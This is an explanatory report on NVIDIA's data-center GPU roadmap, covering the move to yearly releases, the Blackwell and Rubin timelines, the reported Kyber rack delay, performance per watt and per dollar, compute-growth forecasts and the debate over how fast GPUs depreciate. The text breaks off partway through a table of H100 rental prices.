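# NVIDIA's Yearly Release Schedule for Data-Center GPUs

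## How NVIDIA moved to yearly releases, and what has shipped since

NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. In October 2023 it told investors that it would release new data-center chips every year. It had previously released a new design about every two years. Data-center builders plan land, power and cooling around these release dates, and people who forecast AI progress use them to guess how fast the world's computing capacity will grow. Since 2024 a better product has reached customers in each calendar year, but entirely new designs still arrive about two years apart, with an improved version of the previous design in between.

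The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia*, from March 2026, roughly estimates that machines with NVIDIA parts accounted for between 61 and 77 percent of the world's server spending in 2025.

### The parts of the machine

GPUs, or graphics processing units, were first made for drawing images. They do many simple calculations at once, which is also what neural networks need. Data-center GPUs have far more memory than those made for graphics, have fast links to other GPUs, and don't drive a screen. Cloud companies and AI laboratories buy them by the thousand.

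A die is one piece of silicon. The machines that print chips can expose at most 858 square millimeters at once, according to The Next Platform, so a designer who wants more circuitry has to join several dies. NVIDIA joins them inside a package, which also holds the memory and is sold as one GPU. The H100 package of 2022 has one GPU die, while the B200 and Rubin packages each have two. This has caused confusion because NVIDIA for a while counted dies instead of packages, and labelled a cabinet of 72 packages "NVL144".

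An architecture is a new basic chip design, and NVIDIA names each one after a scientist: Ampere in 2020, then Hopper, Blackwell, Rubin and, still to come, Feynman. A refresh is an improved product built on an existing architecture. The H200, for example, has the same Hopper die as the H100 but more and faster memory. Blackwell Ultra, whose GPU is called the B300, is a refresh of Blackwell, and Rubin Ultra will be a refresh of Rubin.

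A rack-scale system is a cabinet of GPUs wired to work as one machine. In the Hopper years, NVIDIA officially linked eight GPUs this closely. With Blackwell, it linked 72 GPU packages and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs) in a cabinet called the NVL72, whose rack design is code-named Oberon. Rubin uses the same layout with a new CPU, Vera, so the whole system is called Vera Rubin. NVIDIA also plans a larger rack, code-named Kyber, with 144 packages.

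FLOP/s measures chip speed in arithmetic operations per second. The number format, such as BF16, FP8 or FP4, determines how many bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits allow more operations per second but reduce precision.

### From two years to one

NVIDIA's old two-year schedule was irregular. The company introduced the P100 in 2016, the V100 in May 2017, the A100 in May 2020 and the H100 in March 2022, so the gaps were about one year, three years and a little under two. It also updated GPUs between generations, doubling the A100's memory six months after launch. It did not have a public timetable. According to The Next Platform, NVIDIA published roadmaps freely in the 2010s but then kept them to itself for a few years until 2021.

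The timetable appeared in October 2023 on a slide in an investor presentation, rather than in a keynote speech, with the words "one-year rhythm". NVIDIA listed the H200 and a Blackwell chip, then called B100, for 2024, and an X100 for 2025, along with variants named GX200, GX200NVL and X40. Nobody outside the company knew what the X stood for. The Next Platform speculated that it might mean "Xavier", a code name NVIDIA had used elsewhere in its range, but said X might simply be a variable.

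Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's co-founder and chief executive, confirmed the plan in June 2024 at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei. He again described a one-year rhythm and named the releases: Blackwell in 2024, Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Rubin Ultra in 2027. In March 2025, at NVIDIA's GTC conference, he added Feynman for 2028.

Huang described the philosophy behind the yearly schedule as simple. NVIDIA designs and builds an entire data center, then takes it apart and sells the pieces, and repeats this every year. The roadmap includes GPUs, CPUs, the switches that join GPUs within a rack, network cards and the racks themselves. Each has its own successors, and NVIDIA's engineers have to make them fit together. Customers can buy the whole system or parts of it. NVIDIA's promise of yearly releases can therefore include years in which the GPU die stays much the same but the memory, switch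 or rack is new.

NVIDIA gave two reasons for the change. Huang argued at Computex that each gain in performance lowers the cost and energy of a given amount of computing, so faster releases make larger AI models affordable sooner. He later emphasized planning more, because customers who have to secure a site and a power supply need to know two or three years ahead what will go into the building. The Next Platform accepts this second reason and says that these customers invest in roadmaps rather than single products.

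SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, also saw a competitive motive at the time. It read the October 2023 slide as an attempt to keep rivals from catching up, since a competitor that spent two years matching one NVIDIA chip would find two newer ones on sale. Both explanations can be true, because a published roadmap helps buyers plan and also gives them a reason to wait for NVIDIA's next chip instead of ordering a competitor's now.

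### Four dates for one chip

Whether Rubin was early or late depends on which milestone counts as its release, and the possible dates span 26 months. Huang named it in June 2024 and formally launched it in January 2026, when he said it was in "full production". Yet NVIDIA began to ramp up production of the components that spring and made its first revenue shipments of complete racks in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

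The table therefore separates four milestones. The announcement is the formal launch of a product, with specifications. First shipment is the first delivery for revenue, excluding samples. Volume shipment is the first quarter in which the product either brought in billions of dollars or led the growth of NVIDIA's data-center sales. The last column gives the date a customer first had a full rack in service, because a hyperscaler (one of the largest data-center operators, such as Microsoft or Amazon) can do little with a GPU until its rack works.

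| Product | Kind | Announcement | First shipment | Volume shipment | Full rack in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | new architecture | Mar 2022 | Aug–Oct 2022 | Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | none (eight-GPU servers) |
| H200 | refresh | Nov 2023 | May–Jul 2024 | Aug–Oct 2024 | none (eight-GPU servers) |
| B200 | new architecture | Mar 2024 | Nov 2024 | Nov 2024–Jan 2025 | Feb 2025 |
| B300 | refresh | Mar 2025 | Jul 2025 | Aug–Oct 2025 | Jul 2025 |
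| Rubin | new architecture | Jan 2026 (named Jun 2024) | Aug 2026 | Aug–Oct 2026 | about Sep 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra | refresh | named Jun 2024 | planned 2027 | planned 2027 | Kyber planned 2027, reportedly 2028 |
| Feynman | new architecture | named Mar 2025 | planned 2028 | planned 2028 | planned 2028 |

Some of these dates are firmer than others. The date of Hopper's first shipments is inferred from a remark in NVIDIA's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). According to VectorShift's summary, Hopper was then in its thirteenth quarter, and counting back from August–October 2025 gives August–October 2022. For the B300, BitcoinMiningStock's *NVIDIA Corporation Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call* attributes that quarter's growth in computing revenue chiefly to the GB300, which pairs the B300 with a CPU. The Rubin rack date is an estimate based on the August shipments plus the month or so that hyperscalers needed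 to get the racks running.

The gaps between successive products (H100, H200, B200, B300 and Rubin) are 20, 4, 12 and 10 months by announcement, about 21, 5, 8 and 13 by first shipment, and about 21, 3, 9 and 12 by volume shipment. Full racks start only with Blackwell, and the gaps between them are 5 and 14 months. These gaps are too uneven to call a regular schedule. The H200 came long after the H100, the B200 followed within about five months, and only the step from B300 to Rubin took close to a year on every measure.

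New architectures are much more regular. Hopper to Blackwell took 24 months by announcement, about 26 by first shipment and 24 by volume. Blackwell to Rubin took 22 months by announcement and 21 by both first shipment and volume, or 19 by racks in service. The pace may have quickened slightly, but two intervals are too few to tell, and the first includes a production delay. NVIDIA plans to release Rubin in 2026 and Feynman in 2028, another gap of about two years.

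### X100, the architecture that did not come

The investor slide listed X100 for 2025. In H100 and B100 the letter stood for an architecture, so a reader in October 2023 could reasonably have taken X100 for a third new design in four years, only a year after Blackwell. Eight months later, Huang's Computex roadmap showed Blackwell Ultra in 2025 and the next architecture in 2026. The Next Platform later wrote that the 2025 products turned out to be Blackwell.

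NVIDIA never said what X100 was, and it did ship a better GPU in 2025, so it kept its word if "new chips every year" is read loosely. If NVIDIA ever planned a new architecture every year, it dropped that plan before the first such year arrived. The October 2023 news would have meant a doubling of pace only under this stricter reading, which nothing NVIDIA has shipped supports.

Other entries have since been dropped from the roadmap. In September 2025 NVIDIA announced Rubin CPX, a separate chip for handling very long inputs, with delivery expected at the end of 2026. By March 2026 Huang had left it off the roadmap. A roadmap like this seems a fair guide to which years will bring a release, but a weaker guide to what will be released.

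### Blackwell's late start

In May 2024 Huang told investors that production shipments of Blackwell would start that quarter and increase the next, and that customers would have data centers running by the quarter after that. In August NVIDIA disclosed that it had changed the chip's mask, the template used to print its circuit, to improve the yield (the share of finished chips that work). In October Huang said the design flaw was entirely NVIDIA's fault, not that of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the chips.

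The repair delayed Blackwell by about one or two quarters. NVIDIA shipped samples in the meantime and began volume production in the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025, when Blackwell brought in about $11 billion. The racks took longer: CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, offered the first NVL72 systems to customers in February 2025, and suppliers kept struggling with overheating, leaking coolant and faulty connections well into the spring.

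NVIDIA did not postpone the B300 to make up for the B200's delay. It announced the B300 in March 2025, exactly a year after the B200, and had it available in volume by the autumn, only nine months after the B200. The delay therefore barely affected the dates of later products, but it shortened the B200's time as the newest product on sale, to the disadvantage of those who had bought it.

The Rubin generation went more smoothly. Hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time Blackwell racks had needed, according to *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026). This was probably partly because NVIDIA kept the Oberon rack with its 72 packages and changed what went inside, so customers and suppliers had already learned how to handle most of the cooling and wiring problems.

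### The Kyber rack and Rubin Ultra

Rubin Ultra was planned as a more ambitious refresh than either of its predecessors. According to the plan The Next Platform described in March 2026, NVIDIA would double the dies in each package from two to four and the packages in each rack from 72 to 144. The new Kyber rack would replace the thousands of copper cables behind an Oberon rack with a midplane, a large upright circuit board in the middle of the rack. Computing units would plug into one side of the midplane, which would connect them to the switches on the other.

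On July 6, 2026, three months after Huang showed the rack on stage, SemiAnalysis reported that it would be more than 12 months late and arrive in 2028, according to The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until 2028* (2026). The fullest account of the claim is 龙's Chinese-language article *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*. The reported problem is that manufacturers could not yet reliably make the midplane, which has 78 layers, pressed together from three boards of 26, with lines no more than 25 micrometers wide. Going back to copper would take over 20,000 cables per rack and add at least 30 percent to the weight.

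SemiAnalysis also claimed that NVIDIA had tried placing two Oberon racks back to back as a stopgap, but gave this up after customers objected to the odd design and the maintenance it would need. James (2026), in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, also reported this cancellation. SemiAnalysis further claimed that NVIDIA had dropped the four-die Rubin Ultra, leaving a two-die version for Oberon racks. If both the delay and the smaller package are real, the 2027 product will have 144 GPU dies per Oberon rack, instead of the 576 per Kyber rack in the March plan.

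NVIDIA denied the delay and said its product roadmap was unchanged, according to Li (2026) in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*. In *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact*, Tu (2026) reported that Taiwanese suppliers thought the problem was unlikely to alter the chip roadmap. Huang also denied that the Rubin Ultra GPUs themselves were late, DonanımHaber reported in Turkish in *Nvidia'nın çeyrek gelirinde rekor*. In mid-July the company said "our roadmap is intact", but Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, noted that Huang had not addressed the rumored delay of the rack from 2027 to 2028.

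These statements are partly compatible. NVIDIA could ship a Rubin Ultra GPU in Oberon racks in 2027, call the roadmap intact, and still deliver Kyber in 2028. SemiAnalysis expects NVIDIA to make up for the missing rack by selling many more Oberon systems, with both Rubin and Rubin Ultra GPUs. SemiAnalysis and NVIDIA directly disagree about the Kyber date, and the evidence so far is one research firm's report and the company's denial. SemiAnalysis gave a specific engineering cause, which lends its report some weight. Suppliers doubt that the chip roadmap is changing, but that is not evidence about the rack.

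Later news has not settled whether a 144-package rack for use on the ground will be ready in 2027. In November NVIDIA still had Rubin Ultra scheduled for that year, but this leaves open both the rack and the number of dies. On December 1 it announced Kyber Galaxy, a system for data centers in orbit, designed with SpaceX and due for launch in 2027. Kyber Galaxy uses circuit boards in place of cables, but it carries the existing 72-package Vera Rubin system, according to a report in Chinese, *黄仁勋在闭门问询中错过GTC，英伟达收涨2.7%* (郑, 2026).

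### November 2026

On November 17, 2026, NVIDIA reported results for the quarter that ended on October 25 and stated that the Vera Rubin NVL72 "has shipped". Total revenue was $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. In August, Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, had forecast that it would make up about 20 percent of data-center revenue. The actual share was nearer 19 percent because total revenue grew faster than she expected, but the dollar figure was almost exactly what her forecast implied. By the start of December, NVIDIA was producing more than 1,000 of the racks a month, as 郑 reports. For Rubin at least, NVIDIA met its plan to ship in volume in the second half of 2026 by every measure in the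 table.

Huang had resigned as chief executive on November 12. Kress, who took over on an interim basis, said with the results that "our roadmap is on track". Kerravala points out that the quarter had closed before Huang left, so its figures cannot show how the company does without him. He is more reassured by the raised forecast for the following year, and because a yearly schedule depends on thousands of engineers and on supply agreements that Kress says run to the end of the decade. The dates for Rubin Ultra and Feynman were all set before Huang resigned, so they give little indication of who would set the dates after 2028. Huang may already have returned, since by December 2 郑 was again calling him the chief executive and wrote that Kress had left the interim post.

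## How much each generation adds, and what that means for compute forecasts

NVIDIA's highest advertised speed for one GPU package rose from about 2 petaflop/s (million billion operations per second) with the H100 to 50 with Rubin, a factor of 25 in just under four years. Much of that increase comes from switching to number formats with fewer bits. When both chips use FP8, Rubin is about 9 times as fast as the H100, and when both use BF16, it is only about 4 times as fast.

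### Speed per package

NVIDIA often advertises speeds with "sparsity", which assumes that the chip can skip many of a model's numbers because they are zero. The table gives speeds without sparsity. The FP4 speeds come from The Next Platform. The other figures come from NVIDIA's published specifications, except the power figures for Rubin and Rubin Ultra, which come from trade press reports that NVIDIA has not confirmed.

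| GPU package | Dies | Memory (GB) | BF16 (petaflop/s) | FP8 (petaflop/s) | FP4 (petaflop/s) | Power (watts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 80 | 1 | 2 | none | 700 |
| H200 | 1 | 141 | 1 | 2 | none | 700 |
| B200 | 2 | 192 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 | 1,200 |
| B300 | 2 | 288 | 2.5 | 5 | 15 | 1,400 |
| Rubin | 2 | 288 | 4 | 17.5 | 50 | 1,800–2,300 (reported) |
| Rubin Ultra (plan) | 4 | about 1,000 | not published | about 35 | 100 | about 3,600 (reported) |

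The B200 and B300 rows are for the versions in NVL72 racks, which run slightly faster and hotter than those in eight-GPU servers. The Rubin Ultra row is based on the four-die plan of March 2026. If NVIDIA ships the two-die version that SemiAnalysis expects, each package will probably be about as fast as Rubin.

Rubin's 50 petaflop/s figure applies only to inference, meaning running a finished model, and relies on the chip compressing data as it works. For training, NVIDIA specifies 35 petaflop/s in FP4, twice the FP8 speed, so 35 is the relevant figure for forecasts of training compute.

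FP8 is probably the fairest single format for comparing these chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, 8-bit formats are now widely used for inference and for training at the major laboratories.

### Where the gains come from

The step from the H100 to the B200 looks like a fivefold gain if each chip runs in its fastest format. Doubling the number of dies contributed a factor of 2, and halving the bits from FP8 to FP4 contributed another 2. Improvements to each die account for the remaining factor of about 1.26. The small gain from better circuits is unsurprising, since both chips use versions of the same TSMC manufacturing process. The B200 package draws 1.7 times as much power as an H100, mostly because of the second die, though each die draws slightly less than the H100's.

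Rubin has the same number of dies as the B200, but each of its dies is 3.5 times as fast in FP8. TSMC's newer 3-nanometer process fits more transistors on a die, and NVIDIA lists 336 billion for the Rubin package, 1.6 times the B200's 208 billion. BF16 speed rose by the same factor. The rest of the FP8 gain probably comes from NVIDIA devoting more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic and running the chip at 1.5 to 1.9 times the B200's power.

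Huang said in March 2026 that Moore's law, the old expectation that computing performance would double every couple of years, "has run out of steam", according to Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026). He argued that further gains must come from designing chips, systems and software for particular uses. The BF16 column supports him, since two new architectures brought only a modest improvement.

The B300 is the hardest release to classify, because it is 50 percent faster than the B200 in FP4 but no faster in FP8 or BF16. NVIDIA increased the memory from 192 gigabytes to 288, which helps with large models and long inputs. (The Next Platform lists 288 for both chips, but 192 is NVIDIA's own figure for the B200.) NVIDIA also sped up one step of the attention calculation, in which a model weighs the parts of its input against each other. In exchange, it removed nearly all the chip's capacity for 64-bit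 arithmetic, which scientific simulations need. A company that trained in FP8 and had enough memory therefore had little reason to wait for the B300.

The next table shows how FP8 speed changed from each chip to the next, relative to resources a buyer might be short of. A value below 1 means the newer chip does worse on that measure.

| Step | Per package | Per die | Per watt of chip power | Per gigabyte of memory |
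|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 to B200 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| B200 to B300 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| B300 to Rubin | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.1–2.7 | 3.5 |
| Rubin to Rubin Ultra (plan) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0–1.3 | 0.6 |

Rubin is the only step that improves every column substantially, while Rubin Ultra's gain would come almost entirely from its extra dies.

A chip gets less done than its arithmetic speed suggests when it has to wait for data from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* summarizes an estimate by Jason Li, published in November 2026, that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The FP8 column therefore understates recent progress for that kind of work.

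### Gains per watt and per dollar

NVIDIA prefers to judge its products by output per unit of power. NVIDIA vice-president Ian Buck called total tokens per megawatt the only key measure, according to Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Buck also argued that the best way to cut the cost of a token is to make a rack 10 to 30 times faster, rather than to sell cheaper GPUs. Such gains far exceed the 3.5 in the FP8 column, so they have to come largely from memory, links between chips, software and narrower formats, and they depend on the task.

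On NVIDIA's earnings call of August 26, 2026, Huang put the company's revenue opportunity per gigawatt of data center at about $18 billion with Hopper, $25 billion with Grace Blackwell and $40 billion with Vera Rubin (鲍, 2026, *英伟达电话会*). Buyers therefore pay NVIDIA 1.6 times as much for a gigawatt of Vera Rubin as for a gigawatt of Grace Blackwell. If speed per watt rises by a factor of k, speed per dollar paid to NVIDIA rises by a factor of k/1.6.

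With the table's figures for the B200 and Rubin, k is between 1.8 and 2.3 in FP8, so a dollar buys 1.1 to 1.5 times as much speed as before. In FP4, with the 50 petaflop/s figure, k is about 2.6 to 3.3, and a dollar buys 1.6 to 2.1 times as much. In BF16, k is close to 1, and a dollar buys about a third to a half less. These estimates assume that cooling and other overheads take the same share of a site's power in both generations.

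Dividing by NVIDIA's revenue may understate the gain per dollar, because the company now sells more of the equipment in each rack. The same calculation gives a gain of only about 6 percent from Hopper to Blackwell. Epoch AI, using prices for the GPUs alone, finds that the B200 delivers 1.76 times the performance per dollar of the H100. Some of the extra $7 billion per gigawatt probably pays for switches, cables and CPUs that Hopper customers bought separately or from other companies.

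The B300 scores 2.33 on the same Epoch scale. Epoch multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so the score appears to count the B300's full 50 percent gain in FP4 speed. If so, the implied price is about 13 percent above the B200's, and a customer who uses only FP8 gets about 12 percent less compute per dollar than with a B200.

Epoch estimates that performance per dollar across all AI chips sold grew 49 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent. Growth was only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then rose to nearly 100 percent a year as buyers moved to Blackwell. The H200 reached customers in the slow period and had no visible effect on this measure, because it has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and Epoch counts the two together.

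Buyers care more about whichever is scarcer, power or money. A company that can't enlarge its grid connection gets the full factor k from a new generation, as long as it can find 60 percent more money. Huang, whose company sells the hardware, told analysts that the ideal would be unlimited computing from each gigawatt, and that a trillion dollars' worth in one gigawatt would be a wonderful result.

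### What a shorter interval does to growth

Suppose NVIDIA releases a new chip every two years, each 2.5 times as fast as the last. If it instead releases one every year, each about 1.58 times as fast as the last, performance grows at the same rate, because 1.58 multiplied by itself is about 2.5.

Moving to yearly releases changes only how far the best chip on sale lags behind a smooth trend. With a release every two years, a chip starts level with the trend and is two years behind when its successor arrives, so the average lag is one year. With yearly releases, the average lag is half a year. Buyers therefore gain half a year of progress once, a factor of about 1.26 (the square root of the yearly growth factor, 1.58). If speed instead grew 2.5 times every year, it would multiply by 244 over six years rather than by 16.

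NVIDIA's record since 2022 is closer to the old pattern than even the modest version of this illustration. The H200 and B300 were no faster in FP8 or BF16 than the chips they refreshed, so gains in those formats still came only with new architectures. From the H100's first volume quarter to Rubin's, speed per package grew by a factor of about 1.8 a year in FP8 and 1.45 a year in BF16. The refreshes brought some benefits forward, but only for customers whose work was limited by memory or could use FP4.

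### How forecasters treat the roadmap

Epoch AI estimates how much computing power companies have bought, mainly from chip makers' revenue, their disclosures and analysts' reports. It converts each chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its 8-bit speed by the H100's. A B200 and a B300 each count as about 2.5. The 90 percent interval for most of its estimates spans a factor of about two.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly 6 in 2023. This trend is fitted to past sales and doesn't use NVIDIA's roadmap. If performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.49 a year, spending has to grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year to produce the rest of the growth. When computing power grows 2.5 times a year, the one-time gain of 1.26 times from a shorter release interval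 equals about three months of growth.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI says the evidence is not statistically significant and the apparent slowdown may reflect a "lull between generations". Rubin's first sales came only after July 2026, so if a lull caused the slowdown, growth should pick up again in the estimates for late 2026.

The best-known forecast that breaks growth into parts is Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean predicted that the world's stock of AI computing would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. He assumed that chip efficiency, meaning speed for a given area of silicon, would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year and chip production by a factor of 1.65.

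The efficiency figure is Epoch's historical trend, and Dean used the roadmap only to check it. He guessed that Rubin would reach 6 petaflop/s in 16-bit formats, six times the H100's speed, and divided that ratio by 2.4 to account for Rubin's larger area of silicon. The result was a 2.5-fold gain over three years, which matched the trend, so he had no reason to raise the growth rate to account for the yearly schedule.

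Rubin reached 4 petaflop/s in BF16, a third less than Dean guessed. It uses about twice as much silicon as an H100, so BF16 performance per unit of silicon roughly doubled over his three-year period, growing by a factor of 1.26 a year. In FP8, the factor was about 1.64 a year. Dean's assumption falls between the two, so it was too optimistic for BF16 and too cautious for FP8.

His totals have held up better. Dean expected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put it at more than 15 million in January 2026. The difference is well within Epoch's margin of error, and the two figures use slightly different units.

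Dean forecast a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2026, and a rough projection gives almost the same number. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the total stock had grown by a factor of 3.3 each year since 2022. If that rate held during 2025, companies added about 10 million H100-equivalents that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the stock to about 41 million. Epoch counts all delivered chips, including those with no data center to house them yet, and doesn't subtract retired ones, so the capacity in use is somewhat smaller.

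### Memory, packaging and power

A better chip lets the same factory output, building or budget provide more computing, which is the main reason to expect faster releases to increase total computing capacity. But each release helps only as much as it improves performance per unit of whatever is in short supply. NVIDIA's sales are already limited by supply. 鲍 reports that in August the company forecast revenue growth of about 70 percent for its next fiscal year, and that Huang said the figure would be much higher without supply constraints. By then NVIDIA had committed $279 billion to supplies and production capacity, according to 苏's *营收翻倍、数据中心暴涨117%，英伟达还能狂奔多久？* (2026).

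Dean expected production to be limited by advanced packaging, which joins dies and memory with very dense wiring, and by high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips placed beside the GPU dies. He thought suppliers would double their raw capacity for both each year, but that newer products would be harder to make, leaving growth of about 1.65 times a year. He expected the wafers on which TSMC makes the dies to become a constraint only after 2027, because AI chips used at most 3 percent of the relevant production in 2023. He thought wafers would then slow the growth of chip production to about 1.25 times a year.

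Later data mostly support him. Epoch AI finds that NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 percent of the world's supply of both this packaging and this memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of advanced chip production. It identifies packaging as the first major bottleneck, from late 2024 to early 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 percent. In August 2026 NVIDIA warned that memory prices would push its gross margin down from 75 percent to 71 or 72 percent by the end of its fiscal year.

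A memory shortage makes some releases much more useful than others. Rubin has 3.5 times as much FP8 speed per gigabyte of memory as the B300. Rubin Ultra, as planned, would have about 40 percent less than Rubin, because it has twice the speed but about three and a half times the memory. If memory still limits production in 2027, replacing Rubin with Rubin Ultra on schedule could reduce the total arithmetic speed NVIDIA can ship. Customers might still prefer Rubin Ultra, since many inference tasks need memory more than arithmetic speed.

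Power limits how many chips owners can switch on after delivery. Epoch estimated in January 2026 that the chips sold by then would draw over 10 gigawatts, and says a whole data center typically uses about twice as much power as its chips. That suggests about 20 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Dean forecast 15 gigawatts for 18 million, or only 0.8 kilowatts each. He was nearly right about the quantity of computing but seems to have underestimated the power it would need, so his forecast of 62 gigawatts for the end of 2027 looks low if the stock does reach 100 million H100-equivalents.

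Yearly releases help most at sites where power is the limit. Epoch finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so NVIDIA releases two products during construction. An owner who can wait to choose the chips gets more computing from the same grid connection, provided the building can cool the newer racks. Software can also increase computing without a newer generation of chips. Buck said that an operator who actively keeps racks below their power limit can fit up to 40 percent more of them into the same reserved supply.

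## The dispute over how fast older chips lose their value

Each improvement in new chips lowers the value of the chips that companies already own. Hyperscalers assume that most servers stay useful for five or six years, and since November 2025 the investor Michael Burry has accused them of inflating their profits by assuming too long a life. Most evidence so far suggests a useful life longer than three years. Few chips break, and A100s from 2020 still rent for about three times what they cost to run. But a chip shortage has held rents up since late 2025, so it is unclear what older chips would earn if supply were plentiful.

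### Three meanings of a chip's life

Depreciation is the part of a machine's cost that its owner counts as an expense each year. The owner pays the whole price at the start but spreads the expense over the machine's useful life, the number of years the company expects to use it. Most large buyers record the same expense each year, which is called straight-line depreciation. A machine's book value is the part of its cost that the owner has not yet counted as an expense.

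Suppose a company buys $30 billion of servers. Its yearly depreciation expense is $5 billion over six years, $6 billion over five or $10 billion over three, but it spends the same amount of cash in each case. Choosing six years instead of three raises reported profit before tax by $5 billion a year for the first three years and lowers it by $5 billion a year for the next three.

A chip's useful life is only management's estimate. Its economic life ends when it no longer earns more than it costs to run, and its physical life ends when it breaks for good, which can be much later.

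### Burry's argument

Burry, who became famous for betting against the US housing market before 2008, argued in posts on X that NVIDIA's new products soon make older ones uncompetitive, yet hyperscalers assume useful lives of five or six years and have mostly been lengthening them. He concluded that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028. DSHR's Blog (2026) quotes him calling the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". The Deep Dive's *Michael Burry Flags Big Tech’s Depreciation Tweaks Could Overstate Earnings* reports his estimate that by 2028 the practice would overstate profits by 26.9 percent at Oracle and 20.8 percent at Meta.

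Other writers often base the argument on yearly releases. Dubach writes in *AI Capex Arms Race* that NVIDIA now releases new architectures annually, but it has not done so. The Deep Dive reports that Burry referred to product cycles of two to three years, which is close to the interval between architectures.

Burry listed the companies' assumed lives in a table. In *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, Friedman reconstructs the total by assuming that the true life is three years and that the companies use a six-year life, which gives an understatement of $50 to $60 billion a year.

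A simpler calculation shows how much Burry's total depends on the assumed three-year life. Suppose the companies buy the same value of servers at the start of 2026, 2027 and 2028. Depreciating them over three years instead of six adds a sixth of the purchase price to each year's expense. By the end of 2028, the three batches have been in use for three, two and one years, so the extra expense adds up to one year's purchases. Buying $176 billion of servers a year would therefore produce Burry's total. If the true life is four years, the total falls to $88 billion, and if it is five, to about $35 billion.

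This calculation covers a modest amount of hardware. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) puts the four largest buyers' planned capital spending for 2026 at about $670 billion, though that includes buildings. If chips last three years, Burry's estimate is probably too low.

### How long the hardware works

According to Zeoli, the claim that data-center GPUs survive only one to three years comes from a single 2024 post that quoted an unnamed Alphabet architect. Tom's Hardware reported the quote but could not verify the person's name.

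*Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) repeats another common figure, a failure rate of 9 percent a year. It comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, when GPU and memory faults interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. Zeoli points out that Meta was counting interruptions, and that a restart fixes most memory errors without anyone replacing the card.

*Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the staff of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, replaced 4 of 448 A100s in 895 days and 2 of 608 H100s in 146 days. Zeoli converts these figures to annual replacement rates of 0.36 and 0.82 percent. With so few replacements, the true rates could plausibly be as high as 0.9 percent for the A100 and 3 percent for the H100. Even at 3 percent a year, five in six H100s would last six years.

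Delta put fairly little strain on its chips. Average utilization was 51 percent for the A100s and 41 percent for the H100s, and liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C. The count also excludes the testing period before normal service, when staff replaced faulty hardware. The H100s had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often per GPU as the A100s, and five months is too short to see how they age. Zeoli cites a harder test at Oak Ridge, a US national laboratory that ran 27,756 V100s at over 80 percent utilization for five and a half years. Only 0.4 percent of them had a double-bit memory error, a kind the hardware cannot correct.

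Cloud companies seem to retire chips for commercial reasons rather than because the chips stop working. Google Cloud's *NVIDIA P100 end of support* gives September 15, 2026 as the cutoff for the P100, ten years after NVIDIA introduced it. Microsoft retired its P100 machines in August 2023, seven years after the chip's introduction. Microsoft kept the V100 for eight years, until September 2025, with extensions in some regions to as late as June 2026.

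These ages count from a chip's introduction, but clouds keep buying a model for years afterwards, so a V100 that Microsoft installed in 2020 would have been only five years old in 2025. Better evidence comes from the chief executive of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired an A100 server, according to Goedecke. Its oldest A100s were then over five years old, which rules out three years as a normal working life there but is little help in judging whether six is right.

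NVIDIA also cites the A100 to argue that its chips have longer useful lives. Zeoli reports that NVIDIA's chief financial officer describes A100s as still fully utilized. But a busy chip may earn much less than it used to, so its rental price matters more than its utilization.

### What older chips earn

Dubach quotes Huang as saying in March 2025 that once Blackwell was shipping, "You couldn't give Hoppers away." Huang was promoting Blackwell at the time, and the rental market has not supported his claim. The table lists Zeoli's hourly rental prices for one H100, alongside the newest NVIDIA GPU shipping in volume at the time.

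| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price | Newest GPU in volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | over $8 | not specified | H100 |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | spot | H100 |
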